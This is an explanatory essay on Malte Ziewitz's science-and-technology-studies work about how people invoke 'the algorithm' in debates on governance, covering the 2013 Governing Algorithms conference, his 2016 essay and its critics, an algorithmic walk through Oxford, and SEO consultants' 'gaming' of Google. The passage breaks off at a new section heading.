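# Malte Ziewitz on "the algorithm" as an object of governance

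## Who Malte Ziewitz is and how the question arose

Malte Ziewitz is a sociologist and ethnographer at Cornell University who studies how people live with systems that rate, rank and score them. Since at least 2011 he has also written about what people are talking about when they say that "the algorithm" decided something or that governments should regulate "algorithms".

Malte Ziewitz works in science and technology studies (STS), the study of how people make and use science and technology. According to IAS's *Malte Ziewitz*, a profile from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, he received a master's degree in public administration from Harvard in 2006 and a doctorate from Oxford in 2012, and joined Cornell in 2014. Ziewitz (2025) signed *Cornell S&TS Mellon Postdoc Opportunity*, a notice to a scholarly mailing list, as associate professor of STS and director of the university's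 Digital Due Process Clinic. Harrington (2021), in *Malte Ziewitz Bio*, lists his subjects as patient feedback in British hospitals, the search engine optimisation industry (firms that help websites climb the search results) and people's attempts to repair a damaged credit score. The clinic grew out of the same interests. According to Ziewitz (2021), in *Website*, it opened in September 2019 and borrows its teaching method from law schools. Its students document the experience of people who feel that an automated system has mistreated them, and look for remedies outside the law.

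### What goes into a score

In computer science, an algorithm is a defined procedure that turns inputs into outputs. *Algorithms and Automation*, an introductory essay in the journal *Cultural Anthropology*, summarizes the technical definitions in much the same way, adding that the procedure must finish in a finite time. It then quotes Grigori, a Moscow data scientist: "A recipe—even a really good one—isn't a bakery."

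Kiviat (2019), in *Credit Scoring in the United States*, calls credit scoring "the paradigmatic example of algorithmic governance", yet much of the system lies outside the algorithm. Companies gather information on thousands of people, search it for patterns associated with unpaid loans, and use those patterns to decide who gets money and at what interest rate. Suppose an American bank refuses a woman a car loan because her score falls twenty points below its minimum. Lenders and card companies had reported her past payments to a credit bureau, which had matched the reports to her name. Analysts at a scoring company had decided what would count as a default, chosen a set of past borrowers to learn from, and weighted each variable. Programmers had put the formula into software, and managers at the bank had picked the minimum. Legislators had barred lenders from using some facts about her,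 such as her race, and had given her a right to dispute errors in her file. The algorithm, in the computer scientist's sense, is the step that turns the file into a number, and it may be little more than a sum.

Suppose further that the trouble was one payment that a lender wrongly reported as late. The calculation then ran as its designers intended. The woman can reasonably say that the algorithm turned her down, but changing the algorithm would not fix the problem. People who work on algorithmic accountability try to make those who build or use automated systems explain and answer for the results. In her case, they would first have to work out which of half a dozen parties owes her an answer.

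In *Algorithm* (2014), the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie describes the same gap between the word's narrow and broad senses in software generally. He points out that engineers begin with a model, which restates a problem and a goal in terms a computer can work with. The algorithm comes next. It is a series of steps for reaching the goal, and several different algorithms may do equally well. Engineers then train the system on data that somebody has selected and labelled, adjust many thresholds, and build the whole into an application that runs on servers. Most of the choices that matter to a sociologist concern the model, the goal and the data. Outside engineering, people use "algorithm" for all of this together, and often for the company too.

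Gillespie sees some use in the broad sense of "algorithm". A reporter can question a system's effects without knowing how its parts fit together, and a critic who says "Facebook's algorithm" holds Facebook responsible for the results. Gillespie cites a 2011 working paper by Ziewitz, among other works, for this last point. But companies can also use the word to avoid responsibility, by blaming "the algorithm" for a bad result as if it ran itself. Gillespie also warns that scholars who settle on the term risk "reifying" what it stands for (Gillespie's word here, not Ziewitz's), which means treating a shifting set of practices and relations as one fixed thing.

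### The conference and its title

Ziewitz was a postdoctoral fellow at New York University when he organised a conference there for 16 and 17 May 2013 with Solon Barocas, Sophie Hood and Helen Nissenbaum, who directed the law school's Information Law Institute. The institute supported the event, as did the university's Department of Media, Culture, and Communication and an Intel research centre for social computing.

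Ziewitz (2013) sent the announcement, *Governing Algorithms*, to a mailing list six weeks before the event. It opens with the claim that algorithms are "increasingly invoked as powerful entities" that govern and sort everything from financial trades to news. The organisers left open whether algorithms really are such entities. They wrote that the nature of these orderings was "far from clear" and asked what exactly algorithms govern. Their list of themes began with "the very idea" of algorithms as a subject and object of analysis, with accountability, secrecy and regulation further down.

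The title was ambiguous on purpose. Francesca Musiani, a scholar of internet governance who attended, writes in *Governance by algorithms* (2013) that the phrase hints at both the governance *of* algorithms, meaning how far political regulation can affect the way they work, and governance *by* algorithms, meaning the power they exert. Her examples of the second are Google's ranking of search results, which determines what most people see, and Amazon's recommendations, which influence what they buy.

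A regulator who wants to govern algorithms and a critic who fears being governed by them both assume that there is an object to govern or fear. The organisers' opening questions don't take that for granted. Musiani's article shows how hard the assumption is to drop. Musiani quotes the line about algorithms being "invoked" as powerful, and three pages later describes Google's PageRank as something that centralises the circulation of information and arbitrates on what is important. But Musiani also treats the ordering of the web as a joint product of users and software, which is nearer to what the organisers had in mind.

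### The provocation piece

Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz (2013) wrote a twelve-page paper, *Governing Algorithms: A Provocation Piece*, for the main speakers to respond to, and posted it in early April. All three signed it, so none of its arguments can be attributed to Ziewitz alone.

Barocas and colleagues begin by remarking that algorithms have become something of a modern myth. They quote writing of the time in which algorithms compete for our living rooms, decide how a billion people get where they are going, and compose symphonies as moving as Beethoven's. They then ask what algorithms "do", what role such arguments assign to them, and how scholars might turn the "problem of algorithms" into something they can usefully study. They aim to "trouble the coherence of the algorithm as an analytical category". A category is coherent in this sense if one explanation can cover everything in it,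 and a living-room gadget, a route planner and a composing program may have too little in common for that.

One of the provocations is to test whether a text would change its meaning if the word "algorithm" were replaced with "computer", "software", "machine" or "even 'god'". Lustig (2022) quotes this test in *Algorithmic Authority*, a study of Bitcoin users first published in 2015. If the meaning would stay the same, the text says nothing about algorithms in particular, and Barocas and colleagues ask what it is about algorithms that leads people to credit them with "all kinds of effects". The sentence "the algorithm turned her down" keeps almost the same meaning when "computer" replaces "algorithm", but "The bank changed its algorithm and kept its computers" does not. The test can therefore separate loose uses of the word from careful ones, but it doesn't show that the category itself is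 incoherent.

The questions about agency bear on who is responsible for what algorithms do. On Lustig's reading, Barocas and colleagues object to describing algorithms as acting on their own because this hides the responsibility of the people who developed them. Lustig accepts the point and extends it to users, who supply the data, and to regulators, who allow a system to run. But Lustig keeps the word "algorithm" because it suggests rigid, formal, quantified procedure in a way that "software" or "machine" would not. The power to act is in any case unevenly spread, since developers can change an algorithm in ways that users cannot, while the algorithm may restrict what users do. This seems a fair defence of the word as long as the speaker means the people as well as the code, because the problem Barocas and colleagues describe begins when the people are left out.

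On automation, Musiani takes from the piece a question about control. Software now carries out analyses that nobody could do by hand, and the results of those analyses go on to settle decisions that people used to make. Who then is the arbiter? And does designing an algorithm amount to claiming authority over more than the algorithm? The questions about regulation, which Musiani also credits to the three authors, are more concrete:

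- whether legal reasoning about these systems should shift to the writing of the code
- whether particular settings call for regulation, or for more of it
- what such regulation would look like, whether it is possible at all, and what effects it would have

The last question Musiani passes on is "what it would mean to resist" algorithms. The woman with the wrongly recorded payment could dispute the entry, try another lender, pay a firm to repair her score or campaign for a new law. Which of these counts as resisting the algorithm depends on what one takes the algorithm to be, and so does what counts as regulating it. Requiring the scoring company to publish its formula would not help her. She might benefit greatly if lenders had to correct their reports within a week, though few people would call that rule a regulation of algorithms.

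### What the speakers and the audience made of it

The conference opened on the Thursday with two talks by practitioners. Robert Tarjan, a computer scientist at Princeton, spoke on "Algorithms as a Computer Scientist Sees Them", and Claudia Perlich, the chief data scientist of an advertising firm, on how big data touches ordinary people. On the Friday morning Nissenbaum welcomed the audience and Ziewitz gave the opening remarks. By the account of NYU Law, he explained the motivation for the conference, pointed out "a few curious features" of algorithms as a subject and object of analysis, and set out the format. In each of four panels one speaker would present a written response to the provocation piece and two other scholars would answer the speaker. The programme, New York University's *Governing Algorithms* (2013), gives the line-up:

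| Main speaker | Paper | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Tarleton Gillespie, Cornell | The Relevance of Algorithms | Kate Crawford, Martha Poon |
| Frank Pasquale, Seton Hall Law | The Emperor's New Codes | Moritz Hardt, Tal Zarsky |
| Lucas Introna, Lancaster | Algorithms, Performativity and Governability | Lisa Gitelman, Matthew Jones |
| Daniel Neyland, Goldsmiths | Bearing Accountable Witness to the Ethical Algorithm | Mike Ananny, Karrie Karahalios |

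Some of these papers were responses only in a loose sense. Gillespie had put a draft of the first paper online in 2012, some months before the provocation, according to the reading list kept by Gillespie and Seaver. Its subject was the algorithms that pick out what is relevant to the public. Crawford responded with ten scenes about whether an algorithm can be "agonistic", a political theory term for a politics of open and lasting contest. In the published version, *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic* (2016), Crawford asks readers to look past the calculation to the spaces of contestation around it. Pasquale pressed the financial industry to justify its use of algorithms and argued for more transparency.

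The two afternoon papers came closer to the organisers' question. Introna distinguished an algorithm's code from its "doing", meaning what happens when it runs among other actors. Neyland, who had been the in-house ethicist on a project to build a video surveillance system, spoke about what it took to make such a system ethical.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist then working as a researcher at IBM, described his reaction to this in *Occupy algorithms*, a blog post from that August (Hardt, 2013). Hardt counted more than a dozen fields in the room and enjoyed the company, but admitted to having spent about an hour trying to learn what "socio-technical performativity of algorithms" meant, and to having forgotten it since. Hardt also noticed the double title and found an "obvious tension" between its halves. Hardt came away with a list of problems for designers, including whether one could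 build a scoring system that people cannot game, and how a surveillance system should protect privacy or avoid misclassifying members of minorities. Hardt also raised the question of who should answer for what such a system does, but had "no idea how to approach this problem".

Hardt had followed the discussion well enough. The post explains, for instance, that a search result that looks neutral contains hundreds of design choices by people the user never sees, which is close to what Gillespie and the organisers were saying. But Hardt still treated an algorithm as a thing that one can make better or worse, and saw mistrust of algorithms as a reason for computer scientists to make better ones. The provocation piece asks why so many complaints about lenders, search companies and police cameras had become complaints about algorithms, which none of the questions on Hardt's list addresses.

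At the end of the conference's second day, audience members lined up at a microphone. In *Governing Algorithms*, the introduction to a journal issue that grew out of the conference, Ziewitz (2016) recalls that the last in line was a young man who said the two days had been extremely interesting, but he was still wondering, "what actually is an algorithm?" Tarjan had given a whole talk on the subject the afternoon before. Ziewitz thought the young man's question was a good one and repeated it as the last line of the essay.

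## The argument from texts: how people talk about algorithms

The young man's question also appears near the start of Ziewitz's 2016 essay, "Governing Algorithms: Myth, Mess, and Methods", published in the STS journal *Science, Technology, & Human Values*. Ziewitz looks at how scholars and journalists write about algorithms rather than answering with a definition, and argues that their way of writing makes people want to ask the question. The essay's first sentence, about algorithms as a modern myth, comes from the provocation piece that Barocas and colleagues wrote for the conference.

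### A drama in two acts

Ziewitz writes that recent talk about algorithms tends to follow the script of "a seductive drama". His example is a three-sentence passage from Diakopoulos's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2015), an article on how journalists can investigate automated systems.

In the first act, the algorithm appears as a powerful actor. Diakopoulos lists what algorithms and their data now decide, from search results and educational evaluations to political campaigns, the design of public spaces and welfare. Ziewitz remarks that such mixed lists have become common and suggest that algorithms matter almost everywhere. He also points out that algorithms are the subject of active verbs: they "adjudicate", "make mistakes" and "exercise their power and influence". Earlier writers on the politics of software, whose slogan was the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's "code is law", thought of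 code as a more or less fixed limit on what people can do, whereas an algorithm that adjudicates seems to act on its own. Diakopoulos knew this earlier work, as his Columbia Journalism Review report *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014) opens with a line from Lessig.

The second act begins when someone tries to find out how the powerful actor works. Diakopoulos writes that complex algorithms operating at scale are opaque, so the public cannot see how they exert influence. Other authors speak of black boxes, and many propose ways to open them. Ziewitz mentions disclosure, reverse engineering (working out a system's rules from its inputs and outputs), value-centred design, public education and audits.

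The drama then reinforces itself, because readers take the algorithm's opacity as another sign of its power. The woman whose bank refused her a car loan might hear that an algorithm turned her down, find that not even the bank can explain it, and conclude that it must therefore be powerful.

Ziewitz only speculates about why the story appeals. The reason may be that political language favours a single decision maker over many entangled causes, and the algorithm easily fits that role. People can then ask who acted, whether we can see how, and whether it was right, as they would with a minister or a judge. This is convenient for voicing a complaint, but it leaves open who this new actor is. Ziewitz writes that the answer at that stage would be "we don't know, but it surely is very powerful".

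### From one algorithm to many relations

For the "mess" in his essay, Ziewitz draws on studies of particular systems by historians, sociologists and anthropologists. He sorts their work by three concerns of the drama: agency, inscrutability and normativity. He uses "normativity" to mean the role of algorithms in politics and ethics.

He cites three researchers on agency. Martha Poon explained the credit scores of the American firm Fair, Isaac through their "material history". Nathan Ensmenger showed that minimax, a procedure for choosing moves in computer chess, belonged to larger social and technical systems. Stuart Geiger found that one cannot separate what Wikipedia's automated editing programs do from the infrastructure that lets them run. Each set out to explain what an algorithm did and ended up also describing much of what surrounded it.

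The work on inscrutability is less uniform. Rob Kitchin listed six ways of researching algorithms, including reading the source code, interviewing the designers and watching what a system does in practice, which suggests that algorithms are less closed than supposed. Fabian Muniesa's study of the Arizona Stock Exchange runs counter to the drama of the inscrutable algorithm. Algorithms can force people to spell out theories and models that would otherwise stay implicit, so automation may make an institution easier to inspect.

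Three philosophers had claimed that algorithms comprise "essential value judgments", but R. J. Anderson and Wes Sharrock called the debate about normativity a muddle. In their view, people's ability to observe and review the practices behind a judgement guarantees its objectivity. This moves the ethical question from the algorithm to the people who use it.

By the end of the review, "sociotechnical systems", "order", "culture" and other terms have replaced "the algorithm". Ziewitz says that algorithms are many different things, and so "there may not be a 'they' at all".

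This conclusion conflates two claims. The first is the doubt that Barocas and colleagues had raised about the category as a whole, which is easy to share when the examples include a chess procedure, a stock exchange and a credit score. The second, for which the evidence is weaker, is that even a single algorithm turns out not to be a definite object once someone studies it closely. Poon can explain a credit score by its history without showing that there is no formula, and a court could still order the company to hand the formula over.

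### Why Ziewitz keeps the word

Ziewitz gives two reasons not to stop at exposing the myth. First, the drama is itself a form of debunking, since people who say that code "really" drives events are correcting earlier researchers who studied users and screens and ignored the inner workings. Debunking the drama would repeat the same move. Second, people still talk about algorithms, and a scholar who drops the subject because the word is confused will miss something important about current politics.

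Ziewitz proposes treating the algorithm as a sensitizing concept, a term from the sociologist Herbert Blumer. Such a concept suggests where to look but leaves open what the researcher will find. Blumer contrasted it with a definitive concept, which lists the features a thing must have to count as an instance. Ziewitz advises researchers to stop looking for "essences with consequences" and to study how people use the figure of the algorithm, and how it comes to matter, in specific situations.

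For the car loan, this would mean tracing the phrase "the algorithm" through the dispute, starting with who first said it and to whom. A loan officer may say it to end an awkward conversation, a lawyer to turn one refusal into a case about thousands, and a scoring company to explain why it cannot discuss the details. Each use changes what the dispute is about and who has to reply. Ziewitz says that algorithms "help enact the problems they account for". To enact something is to bring it about and keep it in place through practices. When the lawyer files a complaint about an algorithm, a wrongly reported payment becomes an algorithmic problem on the record, with experts to call and documents to demand.

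Ziewitz declines to give detailed instructions because a fixed recipe would defeat the purpose. The drawback is that nearly any study can qualify. His special issue includes Lucas Introna on how the plagiarism checker Turnitin shapes academic writing and the kind of student who does it, and Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar who weighs the arguments against credit rankings and proposes better values for judging them. Introna's article clearly does what Ziewitz recommends, but Zarsky's is much closer to an ordinary policy argument. Ziewitz says little about what would fall outside the approach.

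### How much the texts can show

Ziewitz bases his account of the drama on a close reading of one passage and brief citations of a few dozen works. He calls his review of the empirical studies "short and selective", and writes only that talk "tends to" follow the script. He has shown that the pattern exists, but to learn how common it is, someone would have to sample news stories and policy papers, count how often an algorithm is the subject of an active verb, and compare the result with the figures for "company" or "agency".

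Even the chosen passage is more guarded than the analysis suggests. Diakopoulos describes the data as sharing in the decisions and says that algorithms "arguably" make mistakes. In the article's abstract, he writes that automated decisions can amplify the power of businesses and governments, which places the power with institutions, as a critic of the drama would want. A later piece, *The Algorithms Beat*, describes journalists watching the power that others wield "through" algorithms. By contrast, the summary of the Tow Center's 2014 report, *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, follows the whole drama. It calls algorithms "the new power brokers in society", goes on to the obstacles to transparency, and ends with reverse engineering as the remedy. The same research programme thus produced both ways of speaking, and a writer's choice of verb doesn't show what the writer believes about algorithms,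 just as people who say that the White House denied something don't believe that the building spoke.

The loop from opacity back to power is the least supported step in the essay, which cites nobody for it. Frank Pasquale, who spoke at the 2013 conference, does argue that secrecy makes algorithms more powerful. This may well be true, since a lender that hides its criteria is harder to challenge. Someone who reasons this way is making a causal claim about secrecy rather than just following a story.

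Ziewitz also doesn't name a law or a regulator that went wrong because somebody believed the drama. He may think this happens, but the essay is about how people frame problems, and its evidence covers only that.

### Whose word it is

Paul Dourish, who trained as a computer scientist, objected that "algorithm" is a term that belongs to the people who make software, and that ethnographers should take it as seriously as any other community's terms. In *Algorithms and their others*, published in the same year as the essay, he says that a person who says "I do algorithms" at a technical gathering is telling colleagues something different from one who says "I'm a data scientist". He also warns that critics who give the word a meaning of their own are "unlikely to hit home" with the people they hope to influence.

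Dourish distinguishes the algorithm from related concepts in some detail. A program contains much that belongs to no algorithm, such as code for checking errors, reading files and keeping logs. An algorithm may also run in no single place. The one that prevents congestion on the internet governs two computers at once, often with software from two organisations. An algorithm's effects can also change while it stays the same. Faster machines, for example, make new nuclear weapon simulations practical, and with them new weapon designs. Dourish concludes that "the algorithm" may dissolve when an auditor examines a running system closely. He reaches the same result as Ziewitz through a technical argument, but still wants scholars to use the word precisely.

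The anthropologist Nick Seaver objected to deferring to the experts. Carrigan (2019), in *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique*, quotes at length from Seaver's 2017 article on the subject. Seaver did fieldwork at a company that built music recommenders and found that people there also used the word "algorithm" vaguely, for various properties of the whole system. An engineer may give the textbook definition when asked and follow a looser one at work. Seaver therefore calls algorithms "multiples", unstable objects that people enact through their different practices. Outside researchers enact them too. A researcher who tests only inputs and outputs helps make the algorithm a black box, though Seaver does not blame such researchers for the secrecy.

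In a plainer account from Social Science Space (2018), Seaver describes systems such as Facebook's newsfeed as buggy and constantly changing, with "people making little decisions all in and around them". Nobody can single out one part as the real algorithm, the one with the social consequences. This is more useful to the woman at the bank than hearing that there may be no "they", because people who make decisions can be held accountable for them.

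Carrigan also records Seaver applying the same scepticism to companies. Outsiders hear that "Facebook" has claimed something, though nothing intrinsically binds an engineering team to a social media intern or a founder. If so, replacing "the algorithm" with the company's name swaps one convenient figure for another. But the law treats a company as a single party that others can sue, however little its employees agree, and it does not treat an algorithm this way.

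Dourish's warning applies more to critics who make claims about code while using the word loosely than to Ziewitz, who mostly reports how others use it. Dourish also recommends a similar study of how computer scientists invoke, trade, boast of and denigrate algorithms among themselves. But the warning does apply to the line about there being no "they", which a programmer who has written a sorting algorithm would dispute.

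### What a study of the word can miss

Robin Mansell, a communication scholar at the London School of Economics, raised a political objection in a June 2016 keynote, which openDemocracy published as *Surveillance, power and communication*. Mansell names Ziewitz and says that research often stays "very algorithm centric" even when it uses the algorithm only as a sensitizing concept. Mansell points out that those who interpret the results and act on them "are people - they are not algorithms", and says researchers should look instead at the points where somebody acts on a score or a risk flag, and at the states and companies that pay for the systems.

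Ziewitz could reply that specific situations include such people, and that the loan officer is one of them. But a researcher who follows the word "algorithm" will go where people use it. The manager who set the bank's minimum score may never have called it an algorithm, and the executives who decided which borrowers were worth having may have talked only about margins. A sensitizing concept allows a researcher to find these people but doesn't direct the researcher to them. This seems to me the most serious objection, because the people with the most power over a system often have the least need to talk about it.

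A related worry is that work showing how people interpret and argue about an algorithm may leave out what its makers built it to do. If a scoring formula counts some fact against every applicant from one district, it will lower their scores whether or not anybody mentions that fact. In 2019, Lee and Björklund Larsen's *How should we theorize algorithms?* sorted the field into five styles of analysis and placed Ziewitz among those who stay "above the hood", based on his later experiment with an algorithmic walk in Oxford. Lee and Björklund Larsen also point out the reverse risk, that researchers who go under the hood forget the practices around the code.

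Finally, a messy system can still be powerful. Thylstrup (2024), in *The Entanglements, Experiments, and Uncertainties of Algorithmic Regimes*, observes that such systems often thrive on their failures. Companies treat errors as experiments that show what to build next, and can use uncertainty to deflect demands that they answer for the results. Ziewitz never says that messy systems are weak, but a critic who hopes to reduce an algorithm's power by showing how messy it is should expect the company to readily admit the mess and continue as before.

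### Jaton's way out, and the extension to AI

In *Politicizing algorithms by other means*, Florian Jaton and Dominique Vinck (2022) accept that the drama exists and try to escape it. They describe it as a loop in which the power of algorithms prompts calls for regulation, opacity hinders regulation, and that opacity makes algorithms look more powerful. They extend the drama to "machine learning", "big data" and "artificial intelligence", and judge it "more dramatic than ever".

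Jaton and Vinck also make a link to legislation, which Ziewitz left out. An American bill of 2019 would have made large businesses assess the impact of high-risk decision systems. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act sorted systems into four levels of risk and put most of the duties on the high-risk ones. Jaton and Vinck think that both attempts failed to reach the source of algorithms' power, so that algorithms escaped regulators and seemed more unfathomable than before. But the details they give suggest ordinary political causes that could hinder the regulation of any product: a weak enforcement agency and a bill stuck in committee in Washington, and industry lobbying and self-assessment in Brussels. The European proposal has since become law.

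Jaton and Vinck argue that the loop lacks conflict. People worry about algorithms and then go straight to expert procedures, without settling who is on which side. Jaton and Vinck blame the textbook definition of an algorithm, which takes the problem to be solved as given and so leaves people little to dispute.

During fieldwork in a computer science laboratory between 2013 and 2016, Jaton saw how researchers construct the problem an algorithm is meant to solve. He joined a team that wanted an algorithm to detect which parts of a picture stand out. They first needed a "ground truth", a database that pairs each input with the correct output. The team gathered 800 images and, on a budget of about 1,000 euros, paid some 300 online workers to mark them. Turning the marks into target images took another month of tedious work. The team used part of the database to build the algorithm and the rest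 to test it. The algorithm beat its published rivals, as everyone in the laboratory expected, since the test came from the team's own ground truth. Reviewers rejected the paper because the team had tested the algorithm this way.

The team had thus decided what would count as a right answer before the algorithm existed. Outsiders can ask who chose the pictures, who marked them and for how much money, and can trace the answers to particular people and documents. Jaton and Vinck hope that such questions might unite underpaid workers and frustrated doctoral students, but they draw this hope from one laboratory, and their own diagram lists the resulting regulations as "impossible to predict". Still, critics can demand to see a ground truth, which makes it a more practical place to begin than the figure of the algorithm.

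Since then, "AI" has replaced "algorithm" in many of its 2016 uses, just as Ziewitz had noticed "algorithm" replacing "technology" and "system". *Reasoning amidst Machines* (Pause and Purschke, 2025) refers to data-driven algorithmic applications that researchers and the public call artificial intelligence. A report on a Berlin conference, *Workshop on Critical Theory of the Computational* (Weizenbaum Institute, 2025), counts AI systems among the "new actors" that computing has introduced. The older word is still in use. *How to Become an Algorithmic Problem* (Hendrix, 2026) introduces a podcast with a question about life in "a world dominated by algorithms". All three texts are recent examples of the first act, and none of them applies Ziewitz's analysis.

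The analysis needs some adjustment for AI agents. A credit formula does nothing until a bank runs it, so "the algorithm decided" is usually shorthand for a decision by people. An AI agent that receives a goal and picks its own steps may do things that nobody at the company chose or foresaw, in which case an active verb is fair. But "the AI did it" can still be used to excuse the people who built the agent, gave it access and left it running. A critic has to establish which is happening in each case, because the grammar is the same in both.

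## Evidence from an experiment and from fieldwork

In his 2016 essay, Ziewitz advised researchers to watch how people use the figure of the algorithm in particular situations. His own studies of this kind include a walk through Oxford, fieldwork among British search consultants, and a year of contact with people in upstate New York who were trying to repair their credit scores.

### A walk by made-up rules

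The walk belongs to ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make their actions orderly and accountable to one another. Harold Garfinkel, the sociologist who founded the field, got the idea in 1954 while listening to tapes of jurors. According to *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (2024), he noticed that the jurors did not behave like scientists but still cared about "adequate accounts, adequate description, and adequate evidence", which amounted to doing methodology. At Cornell, Ziewitz had a close link to this tradition in Michael Lynch, a former student of Garfinkel's, whom he interviewed for *It's Important to Go to the Laboratory* (Ziewitz and Lynch, 2018).

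Garfinkel taught partly through tutorial cases, exercises that make an ordinary activity strange enough for people to notice how they do it. In one, students wore lenses that turned their view upside down while trying to carry out simple tasks. They were supposed to learn by doing the exercise, which a written description could not replace.

In *A not quite random walk*, Ziewitz (2017) describes a walk that the participants took without a map or GPS, guided by an algorithm they developed on the spot. ASA EMCA's *2020 EMCA Best Paper Award* (2020), the citation for a prize the article won from the American Sociological Association's section for ethnomethodology, adds that Ziewitz had one companion and that they used simple rules to choose a way forward at each intersection. The two recorded what they observed and reflected on the work it took to put the algorithm into practice.

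Ziewitz reports three main findings. The first is that the walkers kept respecifying both their rules and their observations, deciding what a rule required and what they were looking at. Suppose two walkers have agreed to take the next left, and they come to an alley full of bins. They have to turn if the alley is a street, but not if it is only the back entrance to a shop. The rule doesn't settle which it is, because the walkers were thinking of streets when they made it. If they walk on, they have narrowed the rule (to the next left that a car could use, say) and decided that the alley isn't a left, so either of them can later say truthfully that they followed the rule.

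The second finding is that the procedure was sticky. Judging by the prize committee's account, Ziewitz seems to mean that the walkers modified the rules to keep them workable when problems arose, although they could presumably have dropped them and gone wherever they liked.

Third, the walkers treated the algorithm as one intelligible object only at some moments. In the invented example, the two people disagreeing about bins in front of the alley don't need to mention an algorithm. When a friend later asks how they ended up at the sewage works, they answer that the algorithm took them there.

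According to ASA EMCA, the seemingly neutral rules also created ethical dilemmas, and they removed both the need and the opportunity for the two walkers to discuss what each of them wanted. This bears on the drama that Ziewitz had described a year earlier, in which people take an algorithm's opacity as a sign of its power. The Oxford algorithm was not opaque to the walkers, who had made every rule themselves, yet they still used it to settle things they would otherwise have had to discuss. It seems that an algorithm can gain some authority simply because deferring to it is easier than negotiating, though in this case the authority was slight and either walker could have ended it by leaving.

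People who navigate together sometimes keep negotiating. In *Walking the Map App*, Laurier analysed how people walk together while using a map on a phone. One walker stops without the other, turns, or sets off again, and these moves are connected to someone rescaling the map or watching the dot that marks their position. Laurier emphasises how collaborative this is. The difference from Oxford may arise because a map leaves its users to agree on a route, whereas the rules there produced one.

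Ziewitz writes that he examines algorithms "not as techno-scientific objects to be known" but as a figure that people use to make sense of what they observe. This aim differs from the prize committee's description of the article, which says that it "opens the black box of the algorithm and puts people inside". The algorithm was not a black box to Ziewitz and his companion, because they had built it themselves.

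The evidence is thin. Ziewitz helped make the rules, followed them, observed himself and wrote the analysis. He was also looking for the work that goes into following a procedure, and someone looking for such work will usually find it. A second pair of walkers, with a map or no plan at all, would have helped show which effects came from the algorithm and which from walking with another person.

Walkers can also stop and reconsider what counts as a street, which most software cannot do. In a commercial route planner, someone at the mapping company decided long ago whether the alley counts, and the program keeps applying that decision. In the car loan example, someone at the lender had to decide that the wrongly reported payment was late, and the formula treated it as late from then on. The walk is therefore a good model of the people who write rules, prepare the data and fix what breaks, but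 not of the program while it runs.

### Who decides what counts as gaming

Businesses that depend on Google cannot change its rules when those rules stop working for them. In February 2011, The New York Times exposed a scheme that had lifted the American department store J.C. Penney in Google's results. Weintraub (2011) explains in *J.C. Penney gets busted juicing its Google results* that the retailer had bought and traded links to its site on unrelated websites. Google treated links as a sign that people found a page worth visiting, so the store rose to the top of many searches, including during the holiday shopping season. Google then pushed it far down the results, and J.C. Penney fired the firm that handled its search engine optimisation (SEO).

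Weintraub writes that "Google, and reportedly its algorithms, got wind of the activity", which is a good example of the figure of the algorithm. He describes both Google and its algorithms as noticing the activity, but it isn't clear what either did.

In a 2019 article, Ziewitz drew on fieldwork with SEO consultants in the United Kingdom to ask what people mean when they accuse someone of gaming a system. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes the accusation as dividing users into good and bad. That division did not fit what Ziewitz found. Anyone a system ranks has a strong reason to adjust to the ranking, but a business that adjusts too much risks a penalty from the system's operator, and the line between good and bad optimisation keeps moving. The consultants had to work out where the line lay and make their own conduct pass as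 acceptable, which Ziewitz calls ethical work.

The idea of gaming assumes that people would otherwise carry on as usual while being measured. *Experiences of Digitized Valuation* (Lee, Mennicken and colleagues, 2024), an editorial that Ziewitz co-wrote, remarks that systems' subjects are mostly told to "be themselves" so that they don't disturb the measurement. This advice doesn't suit a website well, because a shop that puts one up wants customers to find it and chooses its words and headings accordingly. There may be no earlier, natural version of the site for Google to measure.

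Google has most of the authority to decide which techniques are acceptable. It publishes the guidelines, decides who has broken them and imposes the penalty, which is why Weintraub calls it "the judge, jury and executioner". It also has money at stake. J.C. Penney was reportedly spending $2.46 million a month on Google's search advertising, and Weintraub asks whether advertisers are treated more leniently, but offers no evidence beyond the spending. Ziewitz argues that Google also creates moral ambiguities and leaves the consultants to deal with them, so that being ethical becomes part of how Google governs the people it ranks. The consultants dispute which techniques should count as acceptable.

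Moritz Hardt, the computer scientist who had spoken at the 2013 conference, approached gaming as a design problem. *Occupy algorithms* begins with Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The law doesn't apply to a program that classifies rocks, because rocks, unlike people, don't care about the result and won't spend time and money to get a better one. Hardt's example is the number of books in a family's home, which is said to predict how well a child will do in high school. If a school used it for admissions, parents would soon start buying books. Hardt wondered whether one could design learning algorithms that are provably robust to such manipulation.

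Hardt and Ziewitz agree that gaming need not involve dishonesty. Hardt points out that it persists even where nobody can lie, as with the parents who buy books. But Hardt assumes that the designer already knows which responses are a nuisance, while Ziewitz asks who decided that, and on what authority. Even a provably robust ranking would leave this question open, because somebody must first choose what it should be robust against. If a shop makes a confusing page clearer purely to rise in the results, Google presumably doesn't want its ranking to ignore the change. Hardt's mathematical question is still worth answering, and an ethnographer can't answer it.

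J.C. Penney is a poor example of a blurred line, because most people would say that a retailer that pays for links on irrelevant websites is cheating. Kozlowska suggests better test cases by asking whether it is acceptable to trade links but not to pay for them, and whether it matters if the offender is a struggling small business. Kozlowska also advises developers to plan for fair penalties and a way to appeal. This advice is Kozlowska's own and applies Ziewitz's research to engineering.

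Ziewitz worked with the consultants, who had reason to present their trade as respectable, and their accounts cannot show how Google's staff made their decisions. Some of the material may also be old. According to a profile from the time, he was already studying search optimisation as a doctoral student at Oxford, where he finished in 2012.

More recent research suggests that the trade is still worth studying. Ivanova (2025), in *Algorithmic Labor As a Game*, treats Google's results as a privately owned marketplace in which SEO specialists are responsible for a site's visibility but do not control the conditions. In *From threat to opportunity*, Sax and Wang (2025) examine firms that sell the gaming of algorithms as a service. They worry about equality, since not everyone can pay. Ziewitz himself returns to the subject in *Interrupting Platforms*, a 2026 conference paper about loopholes.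 He compares the consultants, who both maintain and subvert Google Search, to uninvited guests at a feast, and notes that they now also help clients appear in chatbots' answers.

### People who may not know they have a score

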